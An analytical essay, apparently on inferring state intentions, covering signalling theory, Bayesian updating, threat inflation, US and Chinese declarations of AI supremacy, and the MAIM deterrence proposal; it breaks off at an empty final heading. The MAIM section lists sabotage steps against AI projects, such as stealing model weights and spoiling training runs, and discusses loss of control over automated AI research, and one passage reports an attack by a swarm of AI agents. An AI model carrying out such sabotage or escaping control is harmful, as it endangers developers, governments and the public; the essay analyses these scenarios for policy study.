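An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose a threat has a 40 per cent chance of winning a concession and a 60 per cent chance of making the other side arm, which would leave the threatening state worse off by 8. A state that values the concession at 10 can expect to lose 0.8 by making the threat, so it stays silent. A state that values it at 30 can expect to gain 7.2, so it makes the threat. The other side can tell the two states apart by whether they make the threat.

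If the other side is 90 per cent likely to concede, a determined state and a less determined one both gain by threatening, so the other side learns nothing from the threat. If it is 95 per cent likely to arm, both lose by threatening, and even the determined state keeps quiet. In Trager's model, a state ready to fight will therefore sometimes hide this to catch its opponent unprepared.

Hitler was in roughly that position in 1933. Germany was weak, and its neighbours could still have armed themselves or invaded, so he had good reason to talk about peace in public. The British ambassador, Sir Horace Rumbold, noticed that Hitler had been freer to state his aims in the 1920s. Trager's theory explains his later silence better than his earlier frankness, because the theory is about threats between governments, not manifestos.

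### Rosato's pessimism

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that great powers can learn enough about one another to be confident of peaceful intentions. He summarised the argument in 2015 in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know those plans, even in a democracy, and they can lie about them.

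Rosato also rejects the usual indirect evidence. A state's political system does not reveal its plans, because democracies also use force, and a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating a rival. Its weapons are weak evidence because it needs different types for different missions, and states have struggled to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A powerful state can join an international institution and then break the rules. States planning aggression pretend to be peaceful, and peaceful states may pretend to be aggressive to deter attack. Even a correct judgement can become outdated when a new leader takes office or the current one reconsiders.

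Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, tests this view on relationships that other scholars regard as unusually trusting, including those between Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the two superpowers in the last years of the Cold War. He found that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, finds the Soviet case less convincing. The Soviet Union stopped competing because it no longer had the resources, so the case may reveal little about how great powers judge one another.

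Rosato's evidence from the Bismarck era is compatible with Trager's. Russia could learn in 1876 that Germany would probably protect Austria and still be very unsure what else Germany wanted.

The weakness in Rosato's argument is that governments rarely need confidence. They need to know whether a danger has become likely enough to justify the next step. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) notes that a signal is useful if honest states are more likely to send it than dishonest ones, because an observer can then distinguish them "at least probabilistically". A government that raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to 40 per cent is still uncertain but has good reason to change its policy. Britain could not be certain of American or German intentions in the 1930s, but it was right to worry more about Germany, partly because Germany was closer and partly because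 of its conduct.

Yoder concedes a good deal to Rosato. He thinks a state has a harder time proving that it is peaceful than proving that it will fight. A rising state has strong reason to behave well until it is powerful. A peaceful state may be unwilling to disarm as proof, because that would leave it exposed to others. An aggressive state can also attribute its conduct to an issue that its rivals care little about. Yoder cites Nazi Germany, which explained its expansion as the reunification of Germans.

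States sometimes exaggerate their aims instead. Two governments bargaining over a known dispute may each claim to want more than they do, to end up with what they really want. An observer should therefore consider what the speaker stands to gain before deciding whether a statement understates or overstates the speaker's aims. A state that fears other countries will act to stop its rise is likely to understate its aims, while one haggling over territory is likely to overstate them. Yoder thinks China has moved from the first position towards the second, after years of playing down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea.

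Even a large collection of official statements may not show what a government wants. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, examined 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping and concluded that China's aims were clear, lasting and limited. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objected that this material shows what China claims to want, which may differ from what it does want. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), also in *Correspondence*, added that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms Chinese officials normally use when they attack it. They also argued that China had become more willing to take risks as it grew stronger, even if its goals had stayed the same.

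What a government says also depends on its audience. Song and Kim compared more than 31,000 Chinese state media reports on maritime disputes from 2002 to 2021, and found that reports for foreigners emphasized cooperation and peaceful solutions more than reports for Chinese readers did. This gives some support to Robert Vansittart's advice in 1934 to give more weight to what Nazis told their own people than to what they told foreigners. But domestic statements may also be insincere, since a government may boast at home to please its public.

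### How far a statement should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, can express how much an observer should learn:

**odds that the rival is dangerous after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more often dangerous actors make such a statement than harmless ones do. In this invented example, the observer starts with a 5 per cent estimate that a rival is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19.

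| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The rival boasts of future greatness | 1.2 | 1.2 to 19 | About 6% |
| The rival publishes a detailed programme of conquest | 5 | 5 to 19 | About 21% |
| It publishes the programme and also breaks a pledge | 5 × 10 | 50 to 19 | About 72% |

The boast hardly changes the estimated probability that the rival is dangerous, because harmless leaders boast nearly as often as dangerous ones. The programme is much better evidence, but even with it the rival is probably harmless. The probability passes 50 per cent only when the observer also takes into account conduct that is rare among harmless rivals.

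The observer can multiply the two ratios only if the programme and the broken pledge are independent among harmless rivals and also among dangerous ones. This means that, within each group, rivals that publish programmes are no more likely than others to break pledges. Suppose instead that harmless nationalists who write fierce books also tend to break treaties they dislike. The broken pledge might then have a ratio of only 3 for a rival that had already published such a book, and the final probability would be about 44 per cent.

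Repetition can mislead in the same way. Someone who treated ten similar boasts as independent evidence would raise the estimate from 5 to about 25 per cent. But if the speaker is repeating a popular slogan, the last nine boasts add almost no further evidence.

The absence of a declaration is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 10 per cent of dangerous states publish a programme of conquest and 2 per cent of harmless ones do, so that dangerous states are again five times as likely to publish one. If a rival publishes nothing, the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls only from 5 to about 4.6 per cent, because most dangerous states publish nothing either.

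Nobody has a reliable count from which to calculate these ratios, partly because people forget most of the programmes that came to nothing. An honest analyst might say only that the ratio lies between 2 and 10. Starting from 5 per cent, the probability of danger would then rise to between about 10 and 34 per cent. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree must say whether they differ about the rival's earlier record or about the meaning of the new statement.

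### When the estimate justifies action

A government should act when the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed threat. The threshold differs between responses because some do much more harm than others if the alarm is false. The formula also assumes that the response would prevent all of the harm from the threat. If it would prevent only a share *e*, the threshold rises to *F* / (*F* + *eM*).

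The next table, also invented, sets *M* at 100.

| Response | Harm from a false alarm | Threshold if it always works | Share of harm it would prevent | Threshold allowing for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Rearmament | 8 | 7% | 60% | 12% |
| Attack | 150 | 60% | 80% | 65% |

On these figures, a boast that raises the probability to 6 per cent justifies a warning only if warnings always work. A detailed programme of conquest, which raises it to 21 per cent, justifies a warning and rearmament but is far from justifying an attack. Once the chance of failure is included, rearmament is justified at a lower probability than a warning, because in this example new weapons are still useful if the rival ignores every warning.

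At 72 per cent, even the attack passes. But the table leaves out the rival's response. If a dangerous rival would retaliate and do 60 units of harm, that would offset part of the 80 units the attack prevents, and the threshold would rise to 150 / (150 + 80 − 60), or about 88 per cent. If retaliation would do more harm than the attack prevents, as could easily happen with a nuclear power, no probability is high enough.

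Milder responses can also provoke a rival. Trager recounts that in June 1961 Kennedy and Khrushchev each threatened war over Berlin. Khrushchev then approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to consider a nuclear first strike more seriously. In 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China, and Trager argues that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor because it believed the American threats.

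In his 1976 book, Jervis described two patterns that require opposite policies. In the pattern associated with the 1930s, an aggressor takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more. In the other, often associated with the years before 1914, governments that mainly want security arm out of fear and frighten one another further. A warning may restrain an aggressor but make a frightened government more dangerous. If that government responds by arming, the state that issued the warning may wrongly conclude that its suspicions were correct.

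The rule also treats the choice as final, but a government can often take a limited step and learn from the result. Yoder suggests limited containment whatever the rival says, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Alternatively, a stronger state could pull back from one region and see whether the rival takes advantage. Britain tried something similar in 1938 by letting Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. It learned a great deal about Germany's aims when Germany occupied Prague, but Czechoslovakia had already lost its fortifications.

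### How a democracy comes to overrate a threat

A government may have a reasonable estimate of a threat but exaggerate it to the public. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Chaim Kaufmann, a political scientist at Lehigh University, examined how this happened before the invasion of Iraq. Many scholars had expected open debate to protect democracies from such exaggeration, because opponents, journalists and experts would expose bad arguments.

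President George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, had worked with al-Qaeda, was close to having nuclear weapons and already had chemical and biological ones. Kaufmann found that almost none of this was true and that the evidence against most of it was available before the war. For example, critics of the deterrence claim could point out that Saddam had not used chemical weapons against American troops in 1991, when he had them and feared retaliation.

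Kaufmann gave several reasons why the debate failed. The administration framed the question in a way that favoured war. It controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could release evidence that helped its case and keep doubts secret. In September 2002 officials publicised Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as a sign that it was making nuclear material, although specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets. The president also had more authority on national security than any outside expert. The press and the opposition party did little to challenge him, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the public more willing to believe worst-case claims.

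Kaufmann also proposed signs that officials are inflating a threat rather than making an honest mistake. They may make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, choose the worst case on several unrelated questions, or demand less proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones. They may also reason in a circle, which in terms of the update rule means counting one piece of evidence twice. The administration, for example, used Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, then the supposed weapons as evidence of his hostility.

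Other scholars think that democracies, and states in general, more often do too little. In *Unanswered Threats*, published the same year, Randall Schweller argued that threatened states have often failed to recognise a danger, done nothing about it or responded weakly. To respond well, leaders have to agree that the threat exists, agree on a remedy and persuade a reasonably united society to pay for it. In Schweller's view, several of these steps failed in Britain and France between the wars.

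Neither scholar shows which error is more common. Kaufmann studied one false alarm in detail, while Schweller concentrated on threats that turned out to be serious. Counting both errors fairly would be difficult, because when a country arms and no attack follows, historians often cannot tell whether it deterred an enemy or never had one. The two arguments also concern different responses. Attacking Iraq should have required very strong evidence, while the rearmament that Britain delayed in the 1930s required much less. A democracy could make both errors, attacking weak enemies too readily and preparing too slowly for strong ones.

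Preparing for an attack that does not come can also lead a government to dismiss a later threat that is real. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt declared that 1971 would be the year of decision in his conflict with Israel, but no war came that year. In the spring of 1973 he threatened war again, and Israel called up some of its reserves, but no attack came. That autumn Israeli intelligence again judged war unlikely, and the government did not order a large mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

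## Declarations of AI supremacy and how rivals read them, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, presidents, ministries and company executives have announced that they intend to lead, win or dominate in AI. Foreigners often see only a headline or a translated phrase, and don't learn whom the speaker was addressing or whether the speaker had the authority and money to act. Rivals need to know both before inferring much from these announcements.

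### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin held an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Putin said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The quotation usually stops there, as in Meyer's headline, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). But Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and offered to share Russian know-how with other countries, according to Associated Press' *Putin* (2017).

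Putin was predicting what would happen to whichever country led in AI, not announcing that Russia would lead. In his opening remarks he had told the children that some competitors had larger populations and better technology, and Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until 2019. His promise to share did not bind him to anything, and it was easy to make because Russia was behind. Russia's seizure of Crimea three years earlier was much better evidence of what he wanted than either the prediction or the promise.

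### The wording of China's 2030 goal

China's cabinet, the State Council, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and published it twelve days later. In a covering notice, translated in the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it told provincial governments, ministries and central institutions to implement the plan carefully. The plan had an authority that Putin's remark lacked, because the State Council was instructing officials who answered to it. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the plan's goals for three dates.

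| Year | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

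In DigiChina's translation, reaching the 2030 goal would make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". China Justice Observer's translation, *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes Chinese AI as "generally" world-leading by then, a qualifier that DigiChina omits. DigiChina translates *zhuyao* as "primary", but the word can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major AI innovation centre" is also possible, although DigiChina's translation is reasonable.

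Journalists shortened the goal further. The Diplomat's 2017 headline, *China Vows to Become an Artificial Intelligence World Leader*, is fair, because several countries can be world leaders at once. Others wrote that China meant to lead the world, which only one country can do. "Dominance" is stronger still, suggesting that one country could control the others or shut them out. The State Council did not set dominance as a goal, but according to Transformer, the American investor Marc Andreessen later said the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance".

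Chinese sources also supported the ambitious reading. *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), published in English by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Wang Zhigang, China's vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a step towards making the country "a global leader in science and technology". The State Council also wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". Such martial phrases are routine in Chinese planning documents, and the same plan calls innovation "the main direction of attack". But the plan did have military content, since the State Council listed national defence among the uses of AI and wanted civilian and military researchers to share results.

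### What the plan committed Beijing to

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) published the text with a commentary, the first part of which was by Rogier Creemers, one of DigiChina's translators. He thought the plan was "not a moonshot", because the moon landing had one clear objective, whereas the State Council had drawn up something like a Santa's list, with little on how to achieve the items except by spending money. He believed officials had included some phrases only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. But they had also spent real political capital on the plan, and he expected them to put considerable resources into it. He argued that Chinese leaders were mainly trying to solve problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population, and that it was an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination.

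Paul Triolo and Graham Webster asked whose interests the plan served. They pointed to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and would house a new office to promote AI. They expected China to be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, but thought private companies might achieve this without the plan. They also doubted that any nation could lead in AI as a whole, since a company with the best Chinese-language system could not necessarily sell it in other languages. Large language models have since weakened this last argument, because a single model can now work in dozens of languages.

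The money behind the plan was substantial but came from many sources. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, found in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared, and that funds set up by local governments and state-owned companies had put more than $1 billion into start-ups. In February 2017 the central government had also made AI one of its science "megaprojects", which brings considerable funding. Ding concluded that the plan formalised work already under way, and that agencies, cities and companies were each pursuing their own interests under its name.

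Ding considered economic benefit the main immediate motive, and suggested that China might define "winning" differently from the United States. He also built what he called a first attempt at an index of AI potential, using measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to tie. Consistent with his ranking, the State Council itself admitted that China lacked high-end chips, original results in basic theory and enough skilled people.

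Elsa Kania, another of the translators, saw more ambition in the same text. She thought the plan's detail and funding might allow China to surpass the United States, and she stressed its aim of using AI in military command and equipment and to monitor the population. Creemers accepted that military modernisation was a goal, so he and Kania differed over how important it was. Neither described the plan as a bid for sole control of the technology.

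The industrial targets also look modest beside later forecasts. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, valued the 2030 target for the core industry at about $190 billion. He cites a forecast of $827 billion for the world market in 2030 and $224 billion for the American market. On those figures, China could meet its target with less than a quarter of the world market. The comparison is rough, because China's "core industry" and a commercial forecaster's "market" may not cover the same things. A country with a small AI industry could also build a dangerous system. But officials who expected AI to transform the world economy would probably have set a higher target.

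### American declarations, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission had no power to fund or order such a program itself. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He later became an under secretary of state, a post with much more influence over policy.

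On the day the report came out, Lovely looked in it for evidence to support Helberg's statement and found none. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a few times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked why the commission would have left out solid evidence if it had any, though he did not claim that China was not racing. He also found technical mistakes, such as a sentence that treated the company OpenAI as a model. These mistakes are a reason to doubt the commission's expertise, but they are not evidence about China's intentions.

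The writer known as Gwern replied at length in support of Lovely, who reprinted the reply in full. Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu, who had talked to investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing and reported no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in starting one. According to Hsu, people there were confident that China could copy any important American advance within a few years and make more money from it. Hsu had long warned about China's scientific strength, so he had no obvious reason to play it down, but this was one traveller's impression from 2024. Gwern then asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. He thought other countries would see that AGI was possible and start racing in earnest, and that advocates of the race had no plan for what came next.

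The Trump administration made dominance official policy in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The introduction on the plan's website begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On the day the plan was released, the president signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. The officials in charge mostly had a commercial victory in mind. According to the plan's website, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Foreign readers of the website's first line could not have known that these officials cared more about market share than about superintelligence.

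Trump expressed the aim more broadly on 22 July 2026, at an event about household electricity bills. "America's goal must be to dominate the future", he said, in the version quoted by Greminger (2026) in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, and this included being the leading superpower in AI. He was explaining why technology companies should build their own power plants, and he added that the United States was "leading China by a lot", according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). The French headline of Guénet's *IA* (2026) exaggerated this declaration too, translating Trump's ambition as "dominer le monde", or dominate the world.

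The president's authority makes such a remark more important than a commission's advice, and a great deal of money backed it. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* page credits him with attracting more than $2.7 trillion of investment in technology and AI, and adds that the government acquired a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. An administration's own tally may well be generous. Even if it is accurate, companies would build data centres whether they hoped to serve customers or to help their government dominate other countries. The spending is a large commitment that fits both peaceful and aggressive aims, as German conscription was in 1935.

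In September Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Nine days later, at the United Nations, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI and promised that the United States would win superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

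By then the word "superintelligence" had become a poor guide to American aims. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House now writes "super intelligence" and "SI investment" where others would write "AI" and "AI investment", and its list of achievements includes a Presidential Super Intelligence Challenge for schoolchildren. An analyst in Beijing who counts how often American officials mention superintelligence will find a sudden increase in the autumn of 2026, but much of it will come from the change in vocabulary.

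### Company leaders and the decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for American supremacy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that whoever first had superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, would have a decisive military advantage. He compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the leading country could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. He concluded that "the United States must win".

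Aschenbrenner also admitted, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He recommended assuming an all-out Chinese effort anyway, because he expected the party to "wake up" once it saw what AI could do, and because of its record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. His case therefore depends on China's future power and past conduct, not on the translation of the 2017 plan. It would also alarm a Chinese reader because, although he spoke for no government, he described an American lead as something that could disarm China.

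Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Transformer summarises it, democracies would develop AI quickly together and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. The physicist Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against American security interests, and reported that some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Those names are harsher than anything in Amodei's proposal, but an official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the proposal was meant to end his government's rule.

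Amodei's emphasis has since changed. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that in January 2026 he was still arguing, though carefully, that democracies had to outpace autocracies. By September he wanted the leading companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a recent attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents showed how badly such systems could go wrong. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then agreed limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did.

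Amodei still wanted the United States to keep its lead. He argued that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" and might allow China to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop, but found this passage vague. A country can lead in models, drones, factories or cyber defence, and Amodei had not explained which lead would bring military domination or how long it would have to last. Bauschard also asked how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, since Beijing might fear that it was running out of time to act. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from that fear.

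### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The Chinese government has said publicly since 2017 that it wants China to be among the leaders in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not also trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. They found that the leadership had not made AGI a national target and that most influential policy advisers doubted it was close. The government's main programme, the AI+ Initiative, aimed to spread AI through existing industries.

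Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, and the state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money than American companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the research behind Transformer's article, so the two accounts are not independent.

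Computing capacity is harder to disguise than intentions. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. These counts are rough, because sources define a data centre differently and one large site can have more computing capacity than many small ones. But they are consistent with Transformer's report that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones.

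This gap limits China but is weak evidence of its intentions. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so China could be short of computing capacity even if it were racing. How the government uses its scarce chips is better evidence. If it urgently wanted superintelligence, it would probably divert chips from ordinary businesses to a single project, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Supply may also improve. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner saw a reasonable chance that China would be making adequate AI chips on a large scale within a few years.

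There is also evidence that Beijing's aims are larger than its documents suggest. China has a reason to understate them, since a declared race for superintelligence would invite tighter export controls. *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, was franker than the official texts. Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the planning commission and the foreign ministry, urged China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt its AI. He recommended a "land-grabbing" mentality, even at a loss, and compared the strategy to Mao's encirclement of the cities from the countryside.

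Di is at most an adviser, and he was recommending a policy, not reporting a decision. His essay supports the view that some influential people in China want global dominance in the commercial sense Sacks used, but not the claim that they are racing for superintelligence, which Di suspected might never arrive.

The evidence makes a state-led Chinese race for superintelligence before 2026 unlikely, but it is a much poorer guide to 2027. Chinese advisers were sceptical because they thought AGI was distant, but during 2026 AI began solving famous mathematical problems and doing a growing share of AI research. Aschenbrenner predicted that such progress would change minds in Beijing. If he was right, an analyst who relies on the 2017 plan or the AI+ Initiative will notice the change late.

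### How Chinese readers take American declarations

Chinese policymakers have watched American AI closely from the beginning, but a Go match seems to have impressed them more than any speech. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the ancient Chinese game. According to Ding, two professors who advised the State Council on its AI plan called this a "Sputnik moment".

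Ding Gang, an editor at the party newspaper People's Daily, gave the standard public response to American warnings in *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (Global Times, 2025). He attributed the warnings to Cold War thinking and fear of losing technological leadership, and argued that Americans who worried about Chinese military AI were revealing "aggressive intentions" of their own. He was writing in English for a state newspaper and described China as plainly a defensive power, so the column is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to think than of what its officials believe.

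Di, writing for Chinese readers, thought the Americans' ambition was sincere. He believed they hoped to win the whole contest with China by reaching superintelligence first, and he compared their pursuit of it to a Daoist's quest for immortality. But he doubted that they would succeed, and expected an investment bubble to burst. His view gave China little reason to panic or to start a rival project, though further progress in American AI could quickly overturn it.

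Senior Chinese officials have concentrated on the risk of an American monopoly. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his own. He put deepfakes and foreign influence operations first among the dangers of AI and did not mention human extinction. He also called for global cooperation on risks and warned against letting one country monopolise the technology. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, took this warning as a jab at the United States. On the same day, President Xi Jinping asked for rules based on consensus. Putin had also objected to monopoly in 2017. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to object whether or not it would want a monopoly for itself.

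American declarations may also weaken the people in China whom Americans most want to support. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's plan came out in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but the effect is plausible because officials who want fewer restrictions can quote the line as proof that restrictions would make China fall behind.

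### Who gains from race talk

American companies have found the race with China useful when seeking government contracts. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In the same period Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and in 2022 Scale won one worth $249 million. Transformer, the source of these figures, also found that the Pentagon more than doubled its request for AI spending between 2021 and 2024. The companies might have won this business anyway, but they had good reason to keep making the argument.

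Other companies want lighter regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The same firm and OpenAI's president started a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*, a Meta executive praised Trump's 2025 plan, citing "very fierce competition" with China. Even American Beverage, a trade association for soft drink makers, applauded the plan for protecting America's lead, according to a collection of reactions at the American Presidency Project.

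Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they support opposite policies. Anthropic argues that the United States should keep advanced chips away from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's position fits its commercial interests, or at least doesn't harm them.

Individuals have gained as well. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy companies and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's holdings at more than $1.5 billion. The investment could equally show that he is sincere, since he will lose money if his forecast is wrong. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company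 may gain from limits that stop others catching up, although Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic. Critics of race talk have interests too. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

These motives are a reason to discount what the companies say about China, but not to assume the opposite. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In November 2024 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, warned of a "compute gap". This reminded Lovely of the "missile gap" that American politicians warned of in the late 1950s. New intelligence eventually showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The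 data centre estimates that Bauschard cites suggest that the United States also leads in computing capacity.

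## Whether the 1930s justify threats against AI projects

In March 2025, two months after his newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war, Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper described how other countries would stop America from winning outright. It argued that MAIM, a standoff based on threats of sabotage, already existed between the leading AI powers, and recommended that governments keep it stable.

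### What would set off the sabotage

The danger they have in mind starts when a country automates AI research. It might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the country would complete a decade of AI development in a year. It might then lose control of the resulting AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone. Both outcomes threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has a reason to stop the project whatever the country intends.

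Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The threat therefore depends on the rival's opinion of the capability the project will produce. A statement can influence that opinion, but the rival can form it without one. The argument politicians draw from Munich, by contrast, depends on showing that a leader means what he says. The paper's main example of a dangerous project is American, the Manhattan Project for AI that a congressional advisory commission proposed in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily spot it and China would not tolerate it.

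They expect sabotage to escalate through five steps.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Striking data centres or power plants with missiles or bombs |
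| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary because covert sabotage is fairly easy. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. But a government that does not know it has been attacked will not realise it has been warned, so covert sabotage, though the easiest form, is the least useful as a deterrent threat.

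To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments explain these steps to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities. It also proposes that rivals allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. The model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A country could try to escape MAIM by putting its data centres underground, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

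### Would it work?

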